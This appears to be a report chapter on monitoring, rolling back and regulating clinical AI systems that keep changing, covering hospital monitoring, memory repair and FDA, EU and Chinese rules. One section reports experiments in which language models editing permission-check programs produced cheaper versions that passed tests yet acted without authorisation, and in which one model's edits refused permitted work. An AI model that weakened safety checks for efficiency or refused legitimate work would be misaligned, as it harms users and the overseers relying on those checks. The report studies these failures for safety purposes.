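The Mayo Clinic monitors 17 radiology programs that it built itself, which together run more than 10,000 times a week (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026, *State of the AI*). The team began monitoring them in earnest in spring 2024. Before that, it often learned of a problem only when a radiologist complained that results were missing.

Two of the faults were visible in a simple measure, the number of times each program ran per week, which fell to zero. In one case, technicians had changed the description of a type of scan, so those scans no longer reached the program. Staff ran the program on request until the team corrected the routing. In the other, a change to the hospital's computer systems had disconnected the program. The team withdrew it because another model already did the same job.

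A third fault was harder to see. A program that outlines arteries in the head and neck failed more and more often during 2024, but its running average failure rate stayed below 5% because months of good results diluted the recent failures. Each failure also looked like a separate problem when staff reported it. The pattern emerged only in the annual review, which traced the failures to very large images and thin slices, often from a new type of scanner. When the program failed, specialists had to outline the arteries themselves, and the typical turnaround rose from 19 minutes to 44. The team stopped sending these scans to the program and began developing a new model.

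These cases are good evidence that basic monitoring finds real faults, but in most of them the system had failed to produce any output. The team relied largely on staff to notice output that looked normal but was wrong. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of the wider literature, found little direct evidence on live monitoring, and most of the strongest evidence came from a few studies in wealthy countries.

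### Why a known fault can keep running

Detecting a fault does not stop it. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with programs that check permission before an agent acts. Language models repeatedly edited the programs to make them cheaper to run. In each round, the model wrote two new versions from an existing one, and a selection rule determined which version would run next. The test environment recorded every unauthorised action and any permitted work that a program failed to do, so a program could not pass by refusing everything.

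The original program checked with the permission service before every protected action. A more efficient version saved the result and checked again only if the version number on the user's access token had changed. This saved a lot of work, since a full check took 12 units of work and reading the version number took 1. The more efficient version passed every test.

The researchers then introduced delegated permission, in which one person's access depends on another's. Suppose a trainee may release laboratory results because Dr Lee has shared her access. If the hospital withdraws Dr Lee's access, the trainee's should end too. But the version number of the trainee's token doesn't change, so the program that relies on that number keeps releasing results. The original program still works because it checks with the service each time.

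Zhang and colleagues ran 72 such histories with three editing models and two kinds of new permission rule. After the change, 22 of the 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol were unsafe. Those edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to refuse permitted work instead. Those edited by Qwen3 Coder remained correct, as did all the original programs.

Such a fault can persist because the system relies on old scores. Another experiment used parts of OpenEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, two systems that keep an archive of past programs and rank them by score. The scores dated from before the permission change. In 22 of 48 histories, the system kept choosing the same unsafe program even though its archive also contained a correct one. In one history, the program from the third edit still ranked highest after 100 edits, while correct programs from the ninth and thirteenth edits went unused. When the researchers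 updated the scores, the system immediately switched to the program from the thirteenth edit, without writing any new code.

The other cause is the rule "keep the incumbent", which retains the old version when a candidate fails its test. This protects nobody when the old version has failed the same test. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same 42 faulty programs to repair. In the first round, both of GPT's proposals failed in 6 cases and both of Sonnet's in 8. In all 14 cases, the keep rule left the faulty program running, whereas a rule that returned to the original restored safety.

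In a longer experiment, an unsafe program ran in 346 rounds after full testing had begun. Each time, the tests had rejected the current program and both proposals, and the system had kept running the current one. All but one of these rounds involved Qwen3 Coder, so a better editor makes the situation rarer, but the system still needs a rule for what to do when the tests reject every option.

### Retest, return or pause

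Retesting stored versions under current conditions updates their old scores. The table compares 48 histories continued with the old scores to the same 48 continued with updated scores. The independent tests combined events in ways that the original tests did not.

| Scores used | Unsafe on original tests | Fully correct on original tests | Unsafe on independent tests | Fully correct on independent tests |
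|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 22 | 7 | 25 | 6 |
| Updated | 0 | 48 | 3 | 43 |

The improvement is large, but five of the 48 programs that passed the original tests still failed the independent ones, three of them by acting without permission. One of the three saved a separate decision for each request but only one version number for all of them. Rechecking request A updated the shared number, which made the program's outdated decision about request B look current. Only a test that alternates between two requests can expose this fault.

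The system also has to retest the programs it is about to run. In the 72 histories, retesting only the program that the model was about to edit left all 22 unsafe programs running. Retesting the programs about to run removed all 22 on the original tests, even when the model went on editing an unsafe one.

Returning to an earlier version is quick, but that version also needs a fresh test. For each of the 72 histories, Zhang and colleagues took the latest program that had passed the full tests before the permission change. Under the new rules, 20 of these programs were unsafe, 15 had other errors and 37 were fully correct. A laboratory that bought a new analyser and then automatically restored its "last good version" would run the same risk.

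If no stored version passes, the only safe choice left is to pause the program. The researchers created this situation in 24 histories by adding a requirement that even the original program failed. The editing model found a passing repair after one round in 23 histories and after two rounds in the other. The final result was the same whether the current version was paused or kept running, but keeping it running meant using an unsafe program for one round. Pausing also stops permitted work. That may be acceptable for thyroid reports, which a doctor can interpret without the program, but not for a system that nobody can replace at short notice.

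### Where the repair should start

The version that an editor starts from can also affect recovery. Zhang and colleagues gave editors 42 faulty programs and six rounds to repair them. In one arrangement the editors revised the faulty program, and in another they revised the original. The keep rule applied in both. In a third, they revised the faulty program, but the original ran instead whenever no candidate passed. The table gives the number of programs still unsafe at the end, then the number of rounds, out of 252, in which a correct program ran.

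| Editors | Revise the faulty version | Revise the original | Revise the faulty version, run the original if needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three models that had produced the faults | 14 unsafe, 140 correct rounds | 1 unsafe, 212 correct rounds | 0 unsafe, 252 correct rounds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 unsafe, 245 correct rounds | 0 unsafe, 243 correct rounds | 0 unsafe, 252 correct rounds |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 unsafe, 239 correct rounds | 0 unsafe, 249 correct rounds | 0 unsafe, 252 correct rounds |

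The models that had produced the faults repaired 67% of the programs when they started from the faulty version and 98% when they started from the original. The faulty version may have misled them because it still contained the assumption that caused the failure. When the models revised the faulty version, more detailed feedback reduced the number of programs left unsafe from 20 to 14, a smaller improvement that could be due to chance. The two stronger models did well from either starting point, so the starting point matters most when a weaker model makes the repair. Running the original during repairs was the only measure that prevented unsafe actions in every round.

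Editing still reduced running costs with these safeguards in place. In the main experiment, with 288 starting points and 12 rounds, editing for lower cost without safeguards reduced running costs by 60.9%, but only 193 of the 288 final programs were fully correct. Full testing from the start reduced costs by 43.4%, and returning to a version that passed current tests reduced them by 43.5%. With either safeguard, all 288 final programs were correct.

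The savings do not account for the cost of testing. If each version handles only one batch of work before the next edit, testing costs more than the edits save. With 100 batches per version, the two methods still reduce total costs by 37% and 35%.

This is strong evidence about how selection rules behave, because the comparisons used the same programs and the same failures. It is weaker evidence about how often such faults occur, because the researchers designed the tasks, started from correct programs and used tests that were accurate within the conditions they covered. In existing airline and retail tasks, they did not find that unauthorised actions became more common as the agents evolved. A hospital may also have no correct original to restore.

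### What a rollback has to undo

A rollback must restore the whole earlier system, not just the model. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* points out that data preparation, thresholds, software dependencies and connections to other systems can all change what the user sees. If an update also converted free T4 to a different unit, and only the old model were restored, it would process every free T4 result in the wrong unit. The laboratory therefore needs a record of everything the update changed and a stored copy of the earlier version.

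Undoing a faulty update also means dealing with what the faulty version left behind. Suppose the laboratory discovers the June fault in August and restores the May version. The training data now contain two months of wrong reports, and the fault may return if the next retraining uses them. A language-model agent can have the same problem if it keeps using lessons it wrote while the faulty version was running.

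*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens to summaries, saved results and skills when the item they came from is deleted, corrected or made obsolete. In six existing memory systems, between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items remained in use. The paper's own method withdraws every affected item before it starts any repair. It then rebuilds what it can from sound material, tests the rebuilt items and returns only those that pass. No affected item stayed in use, but only 5% to 45% of the items considered for repair were returned to use.

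The method relies on a complete record of which items were derived from which, like those that truth maintenance systems keep. With 1% of the links removed, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in use, because one missing link can hide everything derived after it. Trained weights need a separate repair, since withdrawing stored items barely changed what a model had learned from them. Retraining the model to forget still left most of the outdated items in use.

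Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, developed a method that keeps conclusions with independent support and reruns only the steps that affect the final answer. They tested it on 150 tasks in shopping, travel and customer support, each with a fault they inserted and identified in advance. The method corrected the answer in 85.3% of the tasks, compared with 77.3% when a language model decided what to repair and 40.7% when the researchers erased the whole memory.

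However, when the researchers asked the same question again with the repaired memory, 26.6% of the corrected answers were wrong. The rate was 12.1% when a language model chose the repairs. Rerunning nearly every step reduced the rate to 7.1% but required about four times as many calls to the model. One correct answer doesn't show that the memory is sound, so a maintainer should repeat the failed task after a repair.

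Chen and colleagues surveyed 683 papers and found little evidence on repairing what an agent derived from a faulty item, or on whether the fault returns once the agent resumes learning. They note that one success proves an attack works, but a recovery has to hold wherever the faulty material might be used again.

Actions already taken outside the software still have to be corrected separately. In the thyroid laboratory, staff would have to recheck the reports that the faulty version issued from June to August and contact the doctors of any patients whose treatment might need to change.

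## What do regulators require of systems that change after approval?

A regulator approves the version of a system that the maker has tested. If the thyroid system passes in January and then retrains itself every month, by December doctors are relying on a version no regulator has examined. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. A maker that wants to change it significantly generally has to apply again.

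Applying again for every update would be slow. The FDA received an application for Bayesian Health's sepsis-prediction software in March 2025 and cleared the software in April 2026. A maker that retrained such a program monthly would have produced 13 new versions while it waited. That application covered the whole device, and the FDA might review a single update faster, but it would have to decide within a month to keep up with monthly retraining.

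### Approving changes in advance

The United States uses predetermined change control plans, which state in advance which changes a maker may make and how it will test each one. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Once the FDA has authorised a plan, the maker can make the changes it covers without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. The FDA describes the section as self-executing, meaning makers could use it at once.

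The statute is binding, but most of the detail comes from recommendations in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The current edition (2025) is also final and keeps the same three parts. The thyroid examples below are invented.

| Part of the plan | What the maker sets out | Thyroid example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | each planned change, how often it will happen, and whether software or people will carry it out | retrain every quarter; accept results from a second brand of analyser |
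| Modification protocol | how it will gather data, retrain, test against criteria fixed in advance, and release the update | release only if sensitivity and specificity each fall by less than 2 points |
| Impact assessment | the benefits and risks of the changes, and how it will limit the risks | the new analyser may shift borderline results, so test those separately |

Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*, a summary of the 2025 edition, adds that the impact assessment should consider the changes together as well as individually, which could help prevent bio-creep.

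A plan can't change what a device is for, so the thyroid system could not use one to start diagnosing diabetes. The FDA also expects to exclude from plans most changes to the conditions and patients a device is approved for, though a plan may cover retraining that supports a specific claim about a subgroup of the original patients. The agency wants a plan to contain a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test, so "improve the model as new data arrive" would probably be too vague.

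A maker that departs from its plan usually needs a new submission. If it releases a significant change without one, the device is legally "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can seek to seize it or ask a court to stop its sale. A change that fails a performance criterion in the plan can count as a departure, so the maker can't lower the standard after seeing the results. Rewriting the plan generally requires a new submission too.

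The guidance also covers continuous learning, in which software installs its own updates. The FDA says it will consider plans for this but regards them as more complex. It suggests that makers limit what the software may change and recommends that they discuss the idea with the agency first. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* cautions that a plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning. The maker must still specify the tests in advance, even if software runs them.

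Section 515C also blocks one route to bio-creep. Many makers bring devices to the US market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has changed under a plan, a new device must match the version from before those changes. Otherwise, the new device could be slightly worse than a version that had already declined. This protection ends if the FDA clears the changed version in a later submission, because makers may then use that version for comparison.

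Few makers use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. Of those plans, 83% described how the maker would carry out and test its changes, and 74% described how it would notify users. Dabek and colleagues found that the process was open to makers with differing levels of experience, but could not identify what kept other makers from using it.

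### A plan in use

Fibresolve, a program made by the company Imvaria, reads CT scans of the chest. It helps doctors decide whether a patient has idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, before they turn to a biopsy. In November 2025, the FDA (2025) cleared a plan that allows Imvaria to make three kinds of change:

- alter the design of the model
- train it on new data
- add inputs such as age, sex and breathing tests

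The purpose, the patients and the type of scan have to stay the same. Each new version must perform no worse than the one before, by the same statistical standards as in the original authorisation. The FDA's public summary gives no figure for how large a drop in performance still counts as "no worse".

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) gives the figure and describes the first update. Imvaria's chief executive is a co-author. The paper states that the plan was part of the original authorisation, but the FDA's summary shows that Imvaria added it later.

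Version 2 combines the old model with a new one that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can forcibly breathe out. If the breathing test is missing, the program falls back on version 1. The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients. The percentages they report correspond to these numbers:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it identified, out of 83 | 34 | 37 |
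| Patients without the disease whom it cleared, out of 217 | 188 | 191 |
| Correct results, out of 300 | 222 | 228 |

The two versions disagreed on ten patients, so version 2 must have corrected eight of version 1's errors and made two new ones. The improvement is small enough to be due to chance.

The plan set a non-inferiority margin of 10 percentage points, and version 2 passed easily. Its sensitivity was 3.6 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 points lower to 9.1 points higher. But the margin is generous for a program that finds only 41% of cases, because a version that found 32% could also pass in a large enough test.

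Each version must also meet the original study's endpoints of sensitivity above 30% and specificity above 80%, which limits how far such losses could accumulate. A series of slightly worse updates would eventually miss one of these endpoints, but sensitivity could fall by about 11 percentage points first.

Imvaria tested the versions on the same 300 patients whose data had supported the original authorisation, which makes the comparison between them more precise. But if it keeps using those patients, later versions may end up working better on them than on others. The data also came from registries and trials that collected cases between 2005 and 2018, so the test can't show how an update performs on the newest scanners.

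### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, a general law on AI, sets its strictest duties for systems it classes as high-risk. It requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the law, after any "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

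Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act exempts changes to a learning system from a new conformity assessment if the provider determined them in advance and described them in its technical documents. This resembles the American plan, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the description must be. One assessor might accept "retrain quarterly on data from the same hospitals", while another might ask for every test and threshold.

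Article 15 also requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning in use to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. They must also take suitable measures against any such feedback loops. This duty clearly applies to label feedback, such as false diagnoses that return as training labels, but less clearly to outcome contamination, because that starts with a correct warning rather than a biased output.

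These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, reports that the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

Medical software must also comply with the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has no explicit route for self-learning devices. *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* (Atmaca, Ul Islam and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of guidance on continuously validating adaptive algorithms among the challenges that device rules may not fully address. The regulation deals with changes mainly through the maker's own quality system and notified bodies, the organisations that check devices before sale. It has no direct equivalent of the AI Act's "substantial modification". A planned update could therefore be exempt from reassessment under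 the AI Act and still need a notified body's agreement, so a maker should settle both questions before its first update.

### China

China bars medical algorithms from learning in use, so an algorithm must be locked, meaning that identical inputs always produce the same results. The regulator, the National Medical Products Administration (NMPA), classifies changes between releases as major or minor. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, a change to the algorithm itself normally counts as major and goes to the regulator for review. Retraining on new data counts as major only if it changes performance significantly. The maker manages minor changes through its own quality system.

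Fibresolve's update would probably count as a major change in China, because it added a new model and new inputs. In the United States, the plan allowed Imvaria to release the same update without a new submission.

The Chinese test for new data applies to improvements as well as declines, and its result depends on the number of test cases. Suppose retraining raises accuracy from 90% to 91%. If the maker tests each version on a separate set of 1,000 cases, the difference usually won't be statistically significant. With 10,000 cases each, it usually will be, and the update will need review. A maker that uses more test cases is therefore more likely to have to submit a harmless update. A fixed margin, like the one in Fibresolve's plan, avoids this problem because it is based on the size of the difference.

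### Does locking keep patients safe?

The main argument for locking a program is that the evidence from its approval test still applies a year later. Users also have time to learn where it fails, and false diagnoses can't affect its weights through retraining. Stability also has some value apart from accuracy, since people who worked with Marvin, the simulated assistant, did worse after some updates that made it more accurate.

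However, locking a program doesn't stop the hospital around it from changing. The performance of the sepsis system that Kopanitsa followed declined without any retraining, and the amiodarone alert failed after a drug code changed elsewhere. Nobody had altered either program, but earlier tests would have given doctors false confidence in both. Locking can also keep an error in use after the maker has learned how to correct it.

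Neither side has much direct evidence about patients. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* acknowledges that there is little public, quantitative evidence that China's approach makes AI devices safer. It argues that the small number of approved devices relative to research papers suggests that review screens out weak systems. But a slow or expensive process would produce the same pattern even if it screened out good and bad systems alike.

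The case for more updating has a similar gap. Eglovitch reports that Dabek and colleagues call the low use of change plans a possible "missed opportunity" to improve devices. Their study counted plans and examined their contents, so it doesn't show that devices with plans perform better. Some makers without plans may have had no significant change to make.

The rules give makers a reason not to change a model, because a significant change can trigger a new review, while a gradual decline in an unchanged model's performance does not. Makers must still report harm to patients. Regulators have begun to pay more attention to this kind of decline. *From Bench to Bedside* describes draft FDA guidance from 2025 that discusses plans for detecting data drift after release.

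In *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told banks to validate material changes to their models. They also told banks to review every model at least once a year, even if it had not changed. A credit model left untouched since its approval would therefore still be reviewed after the economy had changed.

Medical regulators could combine the two approaches by locking each release and requiring a review after a set period as well as after a change. This would preserve most of the benefits of a lock and limit how long an outdated release could keep making errors. The case for continuous learning is stronger where conditions change faster than a maker can test new releases, but there the maker would also struggle to show that automatic updates were safe.

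### A hospital model retrained every month

Suppose a hospital buys a sepsis model and wants it retrained each month on local patients. The rules would apply roughly as follows:

| | May the model update itself in use? | What would a monthly release need? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | only within an authorised plan | a plan that covers monthly local updates, or a new submission for each significant change |
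| European Union, once the postponed duties apply | possibly, if the first assessment covered the changes | a description of the changes in the technical documents, and compliance with the device rules |
| China | no | a new locked version, and a review if the change is major |

Some devices don't have a suitable plan. According to the FDA, for example, Bayesian Health's sepsis software has no authorised plan, so each significant retraining would need its own submission.

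The FDA allows plans under which copies of a model at different hospitals change in different ways. The maker has to explain which local conditions justify a change and how often it will happen. But in its guidance, the FDA also recommends that test data generally come from several sites other than those that supplied the training data. Cases from other sites can show that the model still works in general, but not that it has improved for a particular hospital's patients, so the maker would also need to test the model locally.

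The local test is harder. If the hospital treats 40 patients with sepsis in a month and the model catches 80% of them, the estimate of its sensitivity has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so a month's cases could not show that sensitivity had stayed within 5 points of the old version's. A full year's cases would reduce the margin of error to about 4 points, but many of those cases would be months old, and some would have helped train earlier versions. The hospital would do better to prepare a candidate every month and release one only when it has enough evidence.

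The protocol should also state how the maker will handle patients whose treatment the model influenced, because their outcomes can mislead the next version.

### Who has to act?

A maker that retrains the model is responsible for following its plan, recording each change and informing users. The FDA recommends that the labelling describe each change, the data behind it and the device's current performance. The maker must also document changes too small to need a submission in its quality system.

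When a hospital's own data scientists retrain a model it bought, the maker's plan would cover their work only if the plan described those changes and the staff followed its protocol. The hospital could take on a manufacturer's duties by retraining the model, because the FDA takes its definition of a manufacturer from existing regulations, which focus on who designs or produces a device.

Under Article 25 of the EU's AI Act, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. A hospital that did this would be responsible for the new conformity assessment, and the original maker would have to cooperate. In China, the hospital could not let the model learn during clinical use.

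The maker depends on the hospital for information, even when the maker is legally responsible. An outside maker might have taken much longer than the Mayo Clinic's own team to find out why relabelled scans had stopped reaching a program. In the 2011 guidance, banking regulators expected banks to validate their own use of models they had bought, and hospitals could reasonably do the same. Before the first update, the hospital and the maker should agree in writing who supplies independent diagnoses for testing, who approves each release, who tells the doctors and who can order a rollback.

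### Do the rules cover memories and skills?

Medical regulators wrote most of their detailed requirements with trained models in mind, but the legal tests are broader. In the United States, the general test is whether a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A laboratory agent's note to release urgent results without a signature could do that. The AI Act's definition refers to a change to an AI "system", which would include a memory or skill that is part of it.

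China's requirement that identical inputs produce identical results is even stricter. An agent that reads its own earlier notes may handle the same case differently from one day to the next, even if its weights are frozen. On a plain reading, it would break the rule unless its maker also prevented the notes from changing.

The detailed requirements fit less well. An FDA protocol includes a section on retraining, but an agent that saves a lesson doesn't retrain anything. China distinguishes between new data and a new algorithm, and a skill has features of both because it is text learned from experience that works like a program. Each new skill would normally need a review if the regulator treated it as a change of algorithm, but the maker could handle many skills alone if they were treated as data.

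Regulators would also have to decide which entries count as changes to the device. A note that Ms Hart takes biotin affects only her reports, much like any other entry in her record. But a note such as "ignore low TSH in patients who take vitamins" changes how the agent treats everyone, so it is a revision of the system and should get the same testing as a new rule or a retrained model.

An agent might write several such lessons a day, far too many for separate submissions. A plan could limit the kinds of lesson it may save and keep new ones inactive until the whole memory passes a test on held-out cases. The maker would then release the memory in locked versions, as it would a model. But the FDA wants planned changes to be specific, and nobody can list in advance what an agent will learn. The maker would have to convince the agency that limiting the kinds of lesson and testing the resulting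 memory is specific enough.
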